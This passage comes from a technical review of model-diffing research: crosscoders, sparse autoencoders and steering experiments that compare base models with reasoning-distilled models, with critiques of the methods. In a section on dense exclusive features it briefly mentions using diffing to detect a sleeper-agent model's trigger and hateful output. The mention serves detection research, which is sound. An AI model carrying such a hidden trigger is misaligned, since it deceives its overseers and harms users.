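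They also tested which features matter for behaviour. They added the chat version's contributions for a group of features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions diverged from those of the unmodified chat model. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the features with the highest relative norms reduced this divergence by 50% near the start of a response, and the other half reduced it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the lower relative norms reduced it more. Ranking the same L1 features by Latent Scaling instead identified the ones that mattered. I find this more persuasive than the counts alone because it doesn't depend on the choice of cut-offs.

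The same faults appeared in two pairs of Llama 3 models and in the crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues trained independently. All of these comparisons are between base and chat models, so they don't give an error rate for "reasoning-only" features.

BatchTopK can also miss real differences because of the bias towards shared features described above. Minder and colleagues tried selecting the active features separately for each model to remove this bias. This produced more chat-only features but also more decoupling, and the number of features that passed Latent Scaling did not increase.

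### Why exclusive features are often dense

An exclusive feature may reflect a real difference and still be hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared base and fine-tuned versions of small Claude models and found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones. Many of the exclusive features were active in contexts that seemed to have nothing in common.

One proposed explanation for exclusive features being denser than shared ones is that the two compete for places in the dictionary. The crosscoder favours shared features, so an exclusive feature has to be useful more often to get a place when the dictionary is crowded. A feature that merges several unrelated concepts could be useful often enough even if none of the concepts would be alone. In simulations, exclusive features were no denser than shared ones when the crosscoder had 4,096 features for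 450 true concepts, but they were denser when it had 1,024 features for 700 concepts. Real language models have far more concepts than any dictionary has features, so they are closer to the second case.

To reduce the competition, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 features for what the two models share. These features have the same direction in both models and incur only 10–20% of the usual penalty, so they can be active often. Exclusive features then became about as sparse as shared ones, and most were interpretable. In a comparison with the sleeper agent described earlier, about 90% of the exclusive features related to its trigger or its hateful output.

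However, the remedy keeps the L1 penalty for all the other features, so it doesn't rule out shrinkage or decoupling. The two models also still had similar numbers of model-specific features. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues hadn't fully explained why, and they presented the whole study as preliminary. Replacing L1 with BatchTopK doesn't seem to solve the density problem either, since model-specific features were often more active than shared ones in both crosscoders that Minder and colleagues studied.

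Dense features are easy to mislabel because researchers usually name a feature after the texts on which it is most active. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in reasoning models. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used the description to pick out texts on which the feature was active. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model was right 82–84% of the time with the strongest examples, but only 69–73% of the time with examples drawn evenly from all of the feature's activations. A feature whose ten strongest examples all show self-correction may therefore respond to other things when it is less active.

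### Reserving features for each model

The dedicated feature crosscoder, which Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken introduced in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, removes the competition. It divides the dictionary before training into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. A feature reserved for A receives no input from B and has a direction of exactly zero in B. It only has to help reconstruct A, so making it shared would have no advantage.

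Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the dedicated crosscoder on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model. It recovered more of those 102 than a standard crosscoder or a version of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' remedy, especially when the dictionary was small. But it usually also produced more false positives. Some were features for shared concepts that appeared in a section reserved for one model, and others matched no real concept.

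Accepting more false alarms to miss fewer features may be a good trade for a safety audit, as Jiralerspong and Bricken argue, because reviewers can discard a false alarm but can't examine a feature that the tool missed. It is a bad trade for counting how many features reasoning training created. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, they reserved 5% of a dictionary of 131,072 features for each model. Each model therefore had about 6,550 "exclusive" features before crosscoder training started, and would have had them even if the two models were identical.

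Most of the exclusive features did not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a summary of the same work, therefore describes the method as a screening tool. Repeated training runs also gave somewhat different results. A feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all five runs and one for American exceptionalism in four, but some narrower political features appeared in only two or three.

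To check independently whether a feature was exclusive to one model, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map from that model's activations to the other's. They used the map to translate the feature's direction, steered both models, and had a language model judge whether the effects were similar. If they were, the feature was not exclusive. With a base checkpoint and its fine-tuned version, researchers can skip the map and steer the base model with the untranslated direction.

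Dedicated crosscoders may be less suited to comparing base and fine-tuned models. In preliminary experiments on such pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken ran into "mirror features", a problem they trace to earlier work by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) nevertheless includes dedicated crosscoders in a study of RL training, with 3% or 10% of the features reserved. Some of its crosscoders combine a top-k limit on active features with a small L1 penalty, while others use only the limit, so a crosscoder with a top-k rule may still have an L1 penalty.

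### What a corpus of R1 traces favours

The choice of text can also make one model seem to have more new features than another. Baek and Tegmark trained their crosscoders on 200 million tokens of reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1 and 200 million tokens of general text, so half of the corpus was similar to the text DeepSeek used to train the R1-Distill models.

A crosscoder can learn a feature only if the text activates it, and frequent features reduce the total error more. Imagine two equally important features, one found only in a distilled model and the other only in an RL-trained model. Each reduces the squared error by 1 whenever it is active. The distilled model's feature is active on 1% of tokens in R1 traces and 0.1% of tokens in the RL-trained model's own answers, and the other feature has the reverse pattern. Per thousand tokens, they would then reduce the error by these amounts:

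| Training text | Distilled-only feature | RL-only feature |
|---|---|---|
| R1 traces | 10 | 1 |
| RL-trained model's answers | 1 | 10 |
| Equal mixture | 5.5 | 5.5 |

If a dictionary has too few latents to represent every feature and is trained on R1 traces, it is much more likely to learn the distilled model's feature than the RL-trained model's. A researcher could then conclude that distillation adds features and RL doesn't, when the RL-trained model's feature was just rarely active in the corpus.

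The size of this bias is uncertain, but there is some evidence that the corpus matters. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues removed chat transcripts from the training text, the number of exclusive features fell by about 20%. Hu, Ward and colleagues trained their transcoder adapters on traces from QwQ-32B. The adapters nearly reproduced QwQ's accuracy but fell further short of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's. Fine-tuning the whole MLPs on the same traces left a comparable gap, so they attributed it to the mismatch in the data. The two models also differ in size and training, so this result is only suggestive.

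Shi and colleagues trained both models on the same problems, which removes one source of bias. But a crosscoder corpus made up of the teacher's solutions would still favour the SFT model, which learned to imitate them. A fairer corpus would contain general text and equal amounts of text written by each model, including the base.

Formatting can also create differences that have little to do with reasoning. In Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the special tokens that mark conversation turns. Reasoning models have similar markers around their chain of thought. A feature for such a marker may be truly specific to the tuned model without being a mechanism for solving problems.

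### Checks for a reasoning-only feature

A claim that reasoning training created a feature is much more credible if the feature passes these checks:

1. Put both models' activations on the same scale. Then train the crosscoder with BatchTopK, or apply Latent Scaling to the features that an L1 crosscoder marks as tuned-only.
2. Look for a close match to the feature's tuned direction, both among the base directions of all other features and among the features of an SAE trained on the base model alone.
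3. Read a random sample of the text on which the feature is active, including weak activations, and check how often it is active on formatting tokens.
4. Retrain with different random starting weights, and with text written by the base and RL-trained models as well as R1 traces.
5. Remove the tuned direction from the reasoning model and add it to the base model, with random directions of the same length as a control.

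The last check has to use the *tuned* model's direction in both models. If the penalty has shrunk the stored base direction to zero, steering the base model with it will have no effect, whatever the base model can do.

Baek and Tegmark used an L1 penalty. Their paper appeared in March 2025, about a month before Minder and colleagues described the two faults. Its main text reports no equivalent of Latent Scaling, but it does report steering and ablation in both models. Removing features with an NRN above 0.5 lowered the distilled model's scores for words such as "Wait" but hardly changed the base model's. This is good evidence that the distilled model relies on those features, but weaker evidence that the base model does not, because a feature with an NRN above 0.5 by definition has a shorter direction in the base model. If the ablation removed each model's own direction, it removed less from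 the base model.

Shi and colleagues also used an L1 penalty for both their two-model and three-model crosscoders, and their methodology doesn't include Latent Scaling. They intervened on features in both the base and RL-trained models, but chose those features by how much more active they were in the RL-trained model on problems that only that model solved, not by NRN or MAS. The interventions therefore don't confirm that the features labelled as specific to SFT are real.

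Shi and colleagues chose their features using the one-encoder readings mentioned earlier. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye et al., 2026) explains why these readings can be unreliable. If two models have nearly the same activations, adding any matrix M to one encoder and subtracting it from the other barely changes the sum of their outputs. Training therefore leaves M close to its random starting value, and a reading from one encoder alone includes it. In Yu and colleagues' crosscoders, where the two student checkpoints' activations differed by only 7–12%, this arbitrary part was as large as the meaningful part. The problem may be smaller for Shi and colleagues if their models differ more, and their interventions provide separate evidence that the chosen features matter.

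Yu and colleagues' solution, the swap readout, feeds one checkpoint's activations into both student encoders so that M cancels out. Repeating this for the checkpoints before and after training shows how often each one uses a feature. The swap readout can therefore detect an old feature being used on new occasions, which decoder norms can't.

Yu and colleagues chose BatchTopK to avoid the artefacts of L1. They also rescaled the activations for the swap readout and trained on a mixture of reasoning and general text. They studied on-policy distillation, in which a student writes its own attempts and a teacher scores every token, and found no features specific to the trained student. Shi and colleagues used L1 and found many features specific to SFT. This difference may not be due to the L1 penalty, because the training methods also differ and Yu and colleagues' student was already a distilled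 reasoning model. The bias of BatchTopK towards shared features may also have contributed.

Transcoder adapters avoid both of the faults that Minder and colleagues identified, even though Hu and colleagues trained their adapters with an L1 penalty. An adapter represents only the difference between the two models' MLPs, so it has no base direction to shrink and no shared concept to split. But an adapter feature may reflect a slight rotation or rescaling of something the base MLP already computed.

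The most direct test of how much the L1 penalty matters for reasoning models would be to train new crosscoders on Shi and colleagues' checkpoints, using the same text but BatchTopK instead of the L1 penalty. If most of the SFT-specific features still appeared, shrinkage and decoupling would be unlikely to explain them.

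## What have crosscoders and SAEs found in distilled models?

Three research groups have found features in the R1-Distill models that are active when the model doubts a step, checks a result or changes its approach. Steering with some of these features changes how long the model reasons. The evidence that the base models lack these features is weaker.

### Self-reflection and verification in the Qwen models

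Baek and Tegmark trained a separate crosscoder for each of the 1.5B, 7B and 14B R1-Distill-Qwen models, paired with its base model. They sorted the features by NRN and had GPT-4o-mini describe the 100 highest and the 100 lowest. The highest included verification features and self-reflection features, the latter active where a reasoning trace expresses doubt about the previous step. One verification feature was active both during a check of a string of digits against a rule and during a recheck of a polynomial expansion.

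The lowest 100 features, which should be specific to the base model, were sometimes active on reasoning too. Baek and Tegmark think these features only detect the word "wait". Steering the base model with them did not make it correct itself more often, ablating them had little effect, and the base model seldom writes "wait". Latent decoupling is another possible explanation, because it would also leave base-only features that are active on reasoning.

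The average NRN was noticeably larger for the 14B pair than for the two smaller ones. Baek and Tegmark suggest that larger distilled models may have more unique features. However, the 14B model started from plain Qwen2.5 rather than Qwen2.5-Math, so there may have been more for distillation to change. Three pairs are too few to separate the effect of size from the effect of the base model.

The same problem affects their test of feature geometry. They took pairs of words with the same relation, such as man/woman and king/queen, and measured how close the four activation vectors came to forming a parallelogram. The base model generally came closer at 1.5B parameters, but the distilled model came closer at 14B for every relation tested.

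### Steering and a lopsided ablation

Baek and Tegmark also found a direction that made the distilled model's reasoning shorter, in addition to the one that made it overthink "5-1". They asked the model for the next number after 16, 32 and 48. Without steering, it found 64, raised the possibility that the rule was multiplication, and then derived a general formula. With steering, it calculated the differences, reached 64 and stopped. They suspect that this direction is related to features active around concluding statements.

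Longer reasoning was not necessarily better. In the "5-1" example, the steered model twice wrote that the result was 1 before returning to 4. These are individual examples, so they show that a direction can affect the length of a trace but not how reliably it does so.

The ablation experiment was more systematic. Baek and Tegmark chose target words for four kinds of reasoning: "Wait" for self-reflection, "Therefore" and "Thus" for deduction, "Alternatively" for alternatives, and "But" and "However" for contrast. From the features active on these words, they selected those that had an NRN above 0.5 and were among the most frequently active, using cut-offs from the top 0.5% to the top 20%. They set the selected features to zero and measured the average change in the target words' logits (the model's scores before conversion to probabilities). For all four kinds of reasoning, the logits fell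 clearly in the distilled model and hardly changed in the base model.

Part of this contrast follows from the NRN cut-off, which selects features whose directions are shorter in the base model than in the distilled model. If a vector of a given length affects the logit equally in both models, removing a feature with an NRN of 0.8 would lower the distilled model's logit four times as much as the base model's. At an NRN of 0.95, the ratio would be 19.

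The bias could still be small, since most features in these crosscoders have an NRN near 0.5, and the selected ones may be only slightly above it. Repeating the ablation with features below 0.5 would help, because the bias would then favour the base model. If the distilled model still lost more, the difference in lengths could not be the reason.

### Features that raise or lower the chance of "wait"

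In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) looked for features that influence whether R1-Distill-Llama-8B is about to write "wait", instead of sorting features by NRN. Their crosscoders compare this model with its base, Llama-3.1-8B, at layers 7, 15 and 23. Each crosscoder has 32,768 features and was trained with an L1 penalty.

They cut reasoning traces off just before "wait" and let M be the total probability that the distilled model assigns to "wait" in its various spellings. A feature's contribution is the amount by which M falls when that feature is set to zero:

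mⱼ = M − M(with fⱼ = 0).

Calculating this exactly would take a separate run of the model for each of the 32,768 features, on every trace. Troitskii and colleagues used a linear approximation instead:

mⱼ ≈ fⱼ (tⱼ · ∇M).

Here fⱼ is the feature's strength on the last token before "wait", and tⱼ is its direction in the distilled model. The gradient ∇M measures how M responds to a small change in each number of the residual stream. One forward and one backward pass are enough to score all the features. If a feature has a strength of 2 and tⱼ · ∇M is 0.03, its score is 0.06, so removing it should lower the probability of "wait" by about six percentage points. The approximation assumes that M changes linearly as the feature's strength is reduced to zero, which is less reliable for strong features.

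The version that Troitskii and colleagues published at the EMNLP conference uses the logarithm of the probability. Taking the logarithm doesn't change the ranking within a trace, but it gives more weight to traces in which "wait" was unlikely.

After averaging the scores over several hundred traces, they examined the 50 features that raised the probability of "wait" most and the 50 that lowered it most. The top 50 were mainly active on "wait" and "But", in passages of backtracking. The bottom 50 were more varied. Some were active when the model restarted from an earlier step, and others when it was finishing, such as #1565 (full stops at the end of a line of reasoning) and #32252 (final answers).

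The two models shared many features in both groups. Troitskii and colleagues were surprised to find more reasoning-only features in the bottom 50 than in the top 50. They conclude that reasoning training devotes many features to suppressing "wait" as well as to promoting it. This is plausible, because a student model trained on R1's traces has to learn when to carry on as well as when to stop and check. The base model rarely writes "wait", so it has little use for features that prevent it.

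They advise taking the classification with a "grain of salt", citing the work of Minder and colleagues on false exclusives. The attribution formula is also biased because it uses only the distilled model's direction. A feature whose direction there is close to zero scores close to zero, whatever it does in the base model, so it is unsurprising that the top 50 contained no base-only features. The bias doesn't explain why reasoning-only features were more common in the bottom group than in the top one.

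### What steering did to reasoning

To test causal effects, Troitskii and colleagues steered the distilled model with each of the 100 features at ten strengths. They used a single prompt, which asked for three primes that add up to 100, and began steering just before the first "wait". Steering with the bottom features at positive strengths considerably delayed the next "wait", as expected. Doing the same with the top features often made the model repeat "wait" over and over. The researchers think that many of these features help produce the word itself, but they don't know whether the features also trigger a particular kind of reasoning.

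The steering was strong. They scaled each vector to α times the length of the activation they added it to, so at α = 1.5 the added vector was 1.5 times as long as the original activation.

They then tested four features on 100 problems from MATH500, steering only the first 100 tokens because longer steering damaged the text. The unsteered model solved 81 of these problems.

| Feature | Group | Effect in the primes example | Accuracy | Change in median length |
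|---|---|---|---|---|
| #188 | Bottom 50 | Repeated uncertainty | 84% | +28% |
| #744 | Bottom 50 | Return to the initial approach | 81% | +39% |
| #25929 | Bottom 50 | Conclusion | 79% | +21% |
| #31748 | Top 50 | Recall of unrelated facts | 61% | +45% |

With 100 problems, the standard error is about four percentage points, so only the last feature clearly changed accuracy, which it lowered. Steering with any of the four features lengthened the reasoning, even #25929, which had made the model conclude in the primes example. The baseline was the unsteered model, not a model steered with random vectors of the same magnitude, so some of the extra text may come from the model recovering after a large disturbance, whatever the feature represents.

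### Choosing features by the words around them

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) got better steering results with an ordinary SAE. It has 65,536 features, and they trained it on layer 19 of R1-Distill-Llama-8B using a billion tokens, half from chat conversations and half from R1's reasoning traces.

To find reasoning features, they first compared R1's traces with reference solutions to the same problems and listed the words that were much more common in the traces. They discarded words that are also common in books and chose ten of the rest, which express uncertainty, reflection or exploration. Then they gave each feature a ReasonScore:

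ReasonScoreᵢ = rᵢHᵢ^0.7 − oᵢ.

The term rᵢ is the feature's share of all features' average activation near the ten words, from two tokens before a word to three tokens after it. The term oᵢ is its share everywhere else. Hᵢ is the entropy of the feature's activity across the ten words, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and it measures how evenly that activity is spread. If a feature is equally active around all ten words, Hᵢ is 1 and the first term is unchanged. If it is equally active around only five, the first term falls to 78% of its full value, and if it responds to only one, the first term falls to zero.

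Galichin and colleagues read examples of the text that activated each of the 200 highest-scoring features. They judged that 46 of the features consistently matched uncertainty, exploration or reflection. The other 154 might also contribute to reasoning, but their activation patterns were too ambiguous to classify.

Steering with each of the 46 features on MATH-500 (the same benchmark as MATH500 above) improved accuracy by at least half a point in nine cases. It made little difference in 29 and cost up to four points in the other eight. Galichin and colleagues carried forward the nine best and #3942, which shortened the traces. They then took a majority vote over four answers to each problem. These are the results for four of the features:

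| Feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| #61104 | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% |
| #4395 | 56.7% | 95.4% | 52.0% |
| #16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% |
| #3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% |

GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. Feature #16778 lengthened the traces by 14–21%. But feature #61104, which produced the largest gain on AIME, made them slightly shorter on all three benchmarks, so longer reasoning can't explain that gain.

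The improvements may be smaller than they look. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so feature #61104's gain amounts to four more correct answers. Galichin and colleagues chose the nine best features on MATH-500 and reported results on the same benchmark, which favours features that scored well by chance. The GPQA results avoid this selection effect, and the largest gain there was four points.

### Are the features absent from the base model?

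Galichin and colleagues also conclude, using stage-wise diffing, that most of these features emerge only after reasoning training. This method, from Bricken and colleagues, fine-tunes an SAE as the model and text change. Galichin and colleagues started with an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B on SlimPajama, a large collection of general text, then fine-tuned it on R1's traces, on the distilled model's activations, or on both in turn. Each fine-tuning stage used 30% as many tokens as training from scratch.

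At each stage, they counted a reasoning feature as present if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with any feature direction in the SAE. Each cell below gives the figure for the 46 verified features, with the figure for all 200 candidates in brackets.

| Text | Base model | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| General text | 0% (6%) | 0% (9%) |
| R1 traces, after changing the text first | 4% (17%) | 60% (78%) |
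| R1 traces, after changing the model first | — | 51% (73%) |

The comparison between 4% and 60% is the strongest evidence for the claim, because the text is the same and only the model differs. The SAE that reached 60% had two stages of fine-tuning on R1 traces, and the one at 4% had one. But the SAE that reached 51% also had only one, so the amount of reasoning text doesn't explain the gap.

The 46 features came from the distilled model, yet an SAE trained on its activations on general text found 0% of them. An SAE can therefore miss a feature even if the model has the corresponding direction, so the 0% should be read with more caution. The choice of text is less likely to explain the 4% for the base model, where the text was suitable, but the base model may use a direction too weakly, or on too few tokens, for the SAE to learn it.

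The cosine threshold is also strict. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so a direction that training rotated by 50 degrees would count as absent. Even a cosine of 0.5 is a strong sign that two directions are related, because random directions in this model's 4,096-dimensional space almost always have a cosine close to zero. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that they may miss rotated features. Their method missed at least 40% of the verified features even with the right model and text.

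These percentages cover only reasoning features. Without a comparison group of ordinary features from the same SAE, it is hard to know how many directions of any kind would pass the threshold in the base model. A backtracking direction calculated from Llama-3.1-8B's own activations, at an earlier layer, also makes the distilled model backtrack, which is direct evidence that reasoning directions are not completely absent from the base model. The stage-wise result supports the narrower claim that the base model's dictionary has few close matches for these 46 directions.

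### Reasoning or reasoning words?

A feature that is active on "Wait" and "perhaps" may track those words rather than the reasoning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in six models, including R1-Distill-Llama-8B with the SAE trained by Galichin and colleagues. For each model, they selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning traces from ordinary web text, as measured by Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation).

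For every feature, the researchers found the words that activated it most strongly. They then inserted either three of these words or some short phrases into 64-token passages of ordinary text. They tried eight ways of inserting them and classified the feature by the largest effect size (d). They counted a d of 0.8 or more as large, 0.5 to 0.8 as medium and 0.2 to 0.5 as small. The table gives the number of features in each class for two sets of reasoning text, s1K (hard maths problems) and General Inquiry (many subjects).

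| Model and text | Large | Medium | Small | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, s1K | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, General Inquiry | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base), s1K | 37 | 18 | 28 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base), General Inquiry | 26 | 17 | 24 | 33 |

In the distilled model, a few words were enough to activate 77 of the 100 features to some degree on one set and 59 on the other. Taking the best of eight attempts makes a small effect easier to reach, so the first column is more reliable.

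In the two rows for the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, the 100 selected features separated reasoning text from ordinary text at least as well as the distilled model's did, with an average d of 0.85 against 0.68 on s1K and 1.02 against 0.78 on General Inquiry. The SAEs and layers were different, so the exact figures aren't comparable. But this selection method finds "reasoning features" even in a checkpoint that has had no reasoning training, so finding them in a distilled model isn't evidence that distillation added them.

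For features that barely responded to inserted words, Ma and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro guess what each feature detected and write two kinds of counterexample: non-reasoning passages that activated the feature strongly, and paraphrases of reasoning that left it almost inactive. For example, a feature in one Gemma model was active on a passage about "comprehensively" filtering a colony's water supply but inactive on a plain solution to a subtraction problem about stickers. Gemini classified none of the 40 features it examined from Galichin and colleagues' SAE as a genuine reasoning feature, and none of the 248 in the main experiments overall.

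That result depends on a strict definition. To qualify, a feature had to stay inactive on reasoning phrases in other text and stay active when a paraphrase changed the style of the reasoning. The original sticker solution included the model's planning ("the operation I need to perform is subtraction"), while the paraphrase gave only the method and the result. A feature for planning should be inactive on that paraphrase, so it would fail the test. The tests also included no feature that researchers already knew to be genuine, so it is unclear whether any feature could have passed.

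Inserting "Wait" is also a limited test of what a feature does. In a distilled model, "Wait" usually begins a self-correction, so a feature that helps carry out the correction might well be active on it. Steering tests this more directly, but Ma and colleagues steered only three features, all in Gemma-3-12B. Although they describe the changes as minimal or negative, accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 37.9% to 13.6% with one feature and to 20.2% with another. Both are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that steering damaged the model's output. These results don't contradict the gains Galichin and colleagues found with other features in another model.

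Ma and colleagues also did not test the 46 verified features as a group. Those features could be just as sensitive to words, because ReasonScore selects features that are active near ten particular words, although it penalises features that respond to only one.

### Why sparsity may favour words

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect features that track words. Suppose that a reasoning activation has two parts:

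h = a v₁ + b g.

The first part is a cue such as "wait", which always lies along the same direction v₁. The second part is everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, and it is spread randomly over many other directions. An L1 penalty shrinks each component by λ/2 and removes any component smaller than λ/2, as described earlier.

If λ = 1 and both parts have a length of 3, with the second spread over 100 directions, the cue shrinks from 3 to 2.5 and keeps 69% of its squared length. The second part has a typical size of only 0.3 in each direction, below the cut-off of 0.5, so on average it keeps about 3% of its squared length. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only the K largest features, so replacing the L1 penalty with a top-k rule would not solve this problem.

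The conclusion depends on reasoning being spread over many directions. Some reasoning may be, but a decision to backtrack could lie along only one or a few directions, in which case an SAE could represent it as easily as a word. Ma and colleagues present the model as motivation for their tests. They don't rule out features that mix words with reasoning, or reasoning spread over many features.

### The same weights with different text

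Text can change which features dominate even when the model stays the same. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) had R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solve maths problems in its normal reasoning mode and in a mode where its thinking section was forced to stay empty, so that it went straight to the solution. They trained a separate top-k SAE on layer 13 for each mode.

In thinking mode, the most active feature was #4416, which responded to trial calculations and phrases such as "Let's see". In non-thinking mode, the most active was #10770, which responded to mathematical notation and formatting. On easy problems, #4416 accounted for 82 of the 100 strongest activations in thinking mode, and #10770 accounted for 37 of the 100 strongest in non-thinking mode. On the hardest problems, each feature accounted for all 100 in its mode.

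Since the weights were identical, training can't have caused this contrast. If the direct solutions had come from a base model and the long traces from a distilled one, the same contrast could easily have looked like an effect of distillation. But Cheng and colleagues' two SAEs have separate dictionaries, so feature #4416 may have a counterpart in the other under a different number. Their study shows that the dominant features depend on the text, but it doesn't show how many features the two modes share.

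Cheng and colleagues also suppressed three of the most active features while the model was thinking. Suppressing #4416 reduced expressions such as "wait" and "let me" by 19 per 1,000 tokens, which fits its apparent role. Suppressing #28634 increased them by 34 per 1,000 tokens and made the output up to 454% longer and very repetitive. When any one of the three features was suppressed, the model almost never put its final answer in the required box. They infer that the same features support both reasoning and formatting. A simpler explanation is that a model stuck in repetitive thinking rarely reaches an answer. Suppressing any very active feature might also do similar damage, and they report no comparison with equally active features unrelated to reasoning.

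Galichin and colleagues' table shows how both the text and the model affect a single set of features. In the distilled model, changing the text from general writing to R1 traces raised the share of verified features from 0% to 51%. With R1 traces as the text, changing the model raised it from 4% to 60%. A comparison that changes the model and the text together can't separate these effects. Crosscoders avoid this particular problem because both models are run on the same tokens.

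## Does distillation create new features or reuse old ones?

The studies above start with features of a distilled model and then look for them in the base model. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) started with the base model instead. They calculated a direction from its activations and added it to the distilled model, which then backtracked much more often. When they added the same direction to the base model, they saw no backtracking. They concluded that distillation had repurposed a direction that already existed in the base model.

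### A backtracking direction from the base model

Ward and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the pair that Troitskii and colleagues also studied. They didn't train a sparse dictionary. Instead, they took a difference between two averages:

1. The distilled model answered 300 prompts, and GPT-4o labelled the sentences of its reasoning as backtracking or something else.
2. Ward and colleagues ran the base model on the same text and recorded the residual stream at layer 10.
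3. They averaged the activations from 13 to 8 tokens before each backtracking sentence.
4. They subtracted the average for the same positions before sentences of every kind.

In symbols, v = mean(h before backtracking) − mean(h before any sentence). The distilled model wrote the text, but this calculation does not use its activations.

The window usually covers the start of the preceding sentence. In one trace, the model writes a plan to subtract a cylinder's volume from a cube's, then "But wait" and a question about whether the hole lies entirely within the cube. The window is within the subtraction sentence, so the vector is more likely to capture whatever leads to backtracking than the word "wait".

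Vectors from the early window also had a stronger effect. In a comparison using the distilled model's own activations, "wait" and "hmm" made up 0.7% of the words without steering. Steering at a strength of 12 raised this to 52% with a vector from about 12 tokens before the backtracking sentence, but only to 10% with a vector from the beginning of the sentence.

Steering with this direction can trigger backtracking, but the experiment doesn't show that more backtracking improves the answers. When asked for the largest prime factor of 1011, the model with moderate steering wrote "Wait, 1011 divided by 3 is 337", which is correct and helpful. With stronger steering, it kept going back over whether 1011 was prime.

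The base model's vector steered the distilled model about as well as the distilled model's own vector. The cosine similarity between the two vectors was about 0.74. Some similarity is expected, since both models process the same tokens and the distilled model began as a copy of the base model, but chance similarity between the vectors wouldn't explain why the base model's vector steers the distilled model successfully.

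### Why the base model did not respond

Neither vector produced a "wait" in the base model at any strength. Ward and colleagues suggest this is because both models represent some concept along this direction, but only the distilled model's later layers use it to start backtracking.

They measured backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm", which base models hardly ever write, so their result could have other explanations. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) counted "wait" in many models' solutions to MATH-500 problems in *Inherited, Not Invented*. Qwen2.5-32B wrote it fewer than 0.01 times per 1,000 tokens, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote it 3.25 times. If steering made a base model recheck its work in other words, a count of "wait" and "hmm" would stay at zero.

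Even in the distilled model, the keyword count is only a rough measure of backtracking. Without steering, GPT-4o agreed that 63% of the sentences the keyword method flagged were backtracking, and the method found 65% of the sentences GPT-4o had labelled as backtracking. Ward and colleagues read the flagged sentences and judged about 83% to be real backtracking, so some of the disagreement arose because GPT-4o mislabelled sentences.

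A zero count also can't distinguish a missing connection from a high threshold. Suppose that steering at a strength of 8 adds 4 to the log-odds of "wait" in both models, but that they start from different places:

| Model | Log-odds before | Probability before | Log-odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | −4 | 1.8% | 0 | 50% |
| Base | −12 | 0.0006% | −8 | 0.03% |

The direction has the same effect on both models here, but "wait" would appear throughout one model's output and almost never in the other's. Distillation would then have made the word easier to trigger without building a new connection. Measuring the change in log-odds, instead of counting words, would show whether distillation built one.

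The base model may also have been responding just to the tone of the text, since text that leads up to a change of course often sounds unsure. If the distilled model now backtracks in response to the same signal, this would still count as reuse, but of a sensitivity to tone, which is much simpler than the ability to notice a mistake.

### Is it just a direction for the word "wait"?

Ward and colleagues used the logit lens to test whether the vector works by directly raising the score of "wait". The logit lens multiplies a direction by the unembedding matrix, the last step in turning activations into token scores, to show which tokens the direction would promote if it reached the output unchanged. The base model's vector at layer 10 barely raised the scores of tokens containing "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did promote these words, but they were less effective at causing backtracking.

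This rules out the simplest word-level explanation, but it doesn't show that the concept is sophisticated. The logit lens skips the layers between layer 10 and the output, and a single later layer could turn the direction into "wait".

Ward and colleagues also steered with the average activation, with random noise, with a scaled copy of the current activation, and with vectors for two other activities, deduction and setting up a problem. The backtracking vector produced far more "wait" tokens than any of these. But random noise also made the distilled model backtrack more while its text stayed coherent, so part of the model's tendency to say "wait" may be a general response to disturbed activations.

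### What the direction might represent

In a LessWrong forum post summarizing the work, Ward, Lin and colleagues write that they aren't sure what concept the vector represents, or whether it represents a single concept. They tested whether it might be something like uncertainty, but the results were inconclusive.

The direction is also a poor detector of backtracking. It is present to some degree on a large share of tokens, and Ward and colleagues found that backtracking sometimes occurred without it and sometimes did not follow when it was present. Steering with it at low strengths had little effect. The researchers suggest it is one of several signals the distilled model combines.

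Two later studies of models that had already been through reasoning training found directions that would fit. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked in Qwen3-8B for a direction that tracks whether the model's current approach is likely to succeed. They used invented conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule and a user answers +1 or −1. They compared activations before and after the word that satisfies the rule, in the first paragraph the assistant writes after discovering it.

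This direction carried over to competition mathematics. The model's activations along it dropped sharply just before phrases such as "Wait" and "Actually". Steering towards lower values increased the number of solutions with backtracking, and steering towards higher values reduced it.

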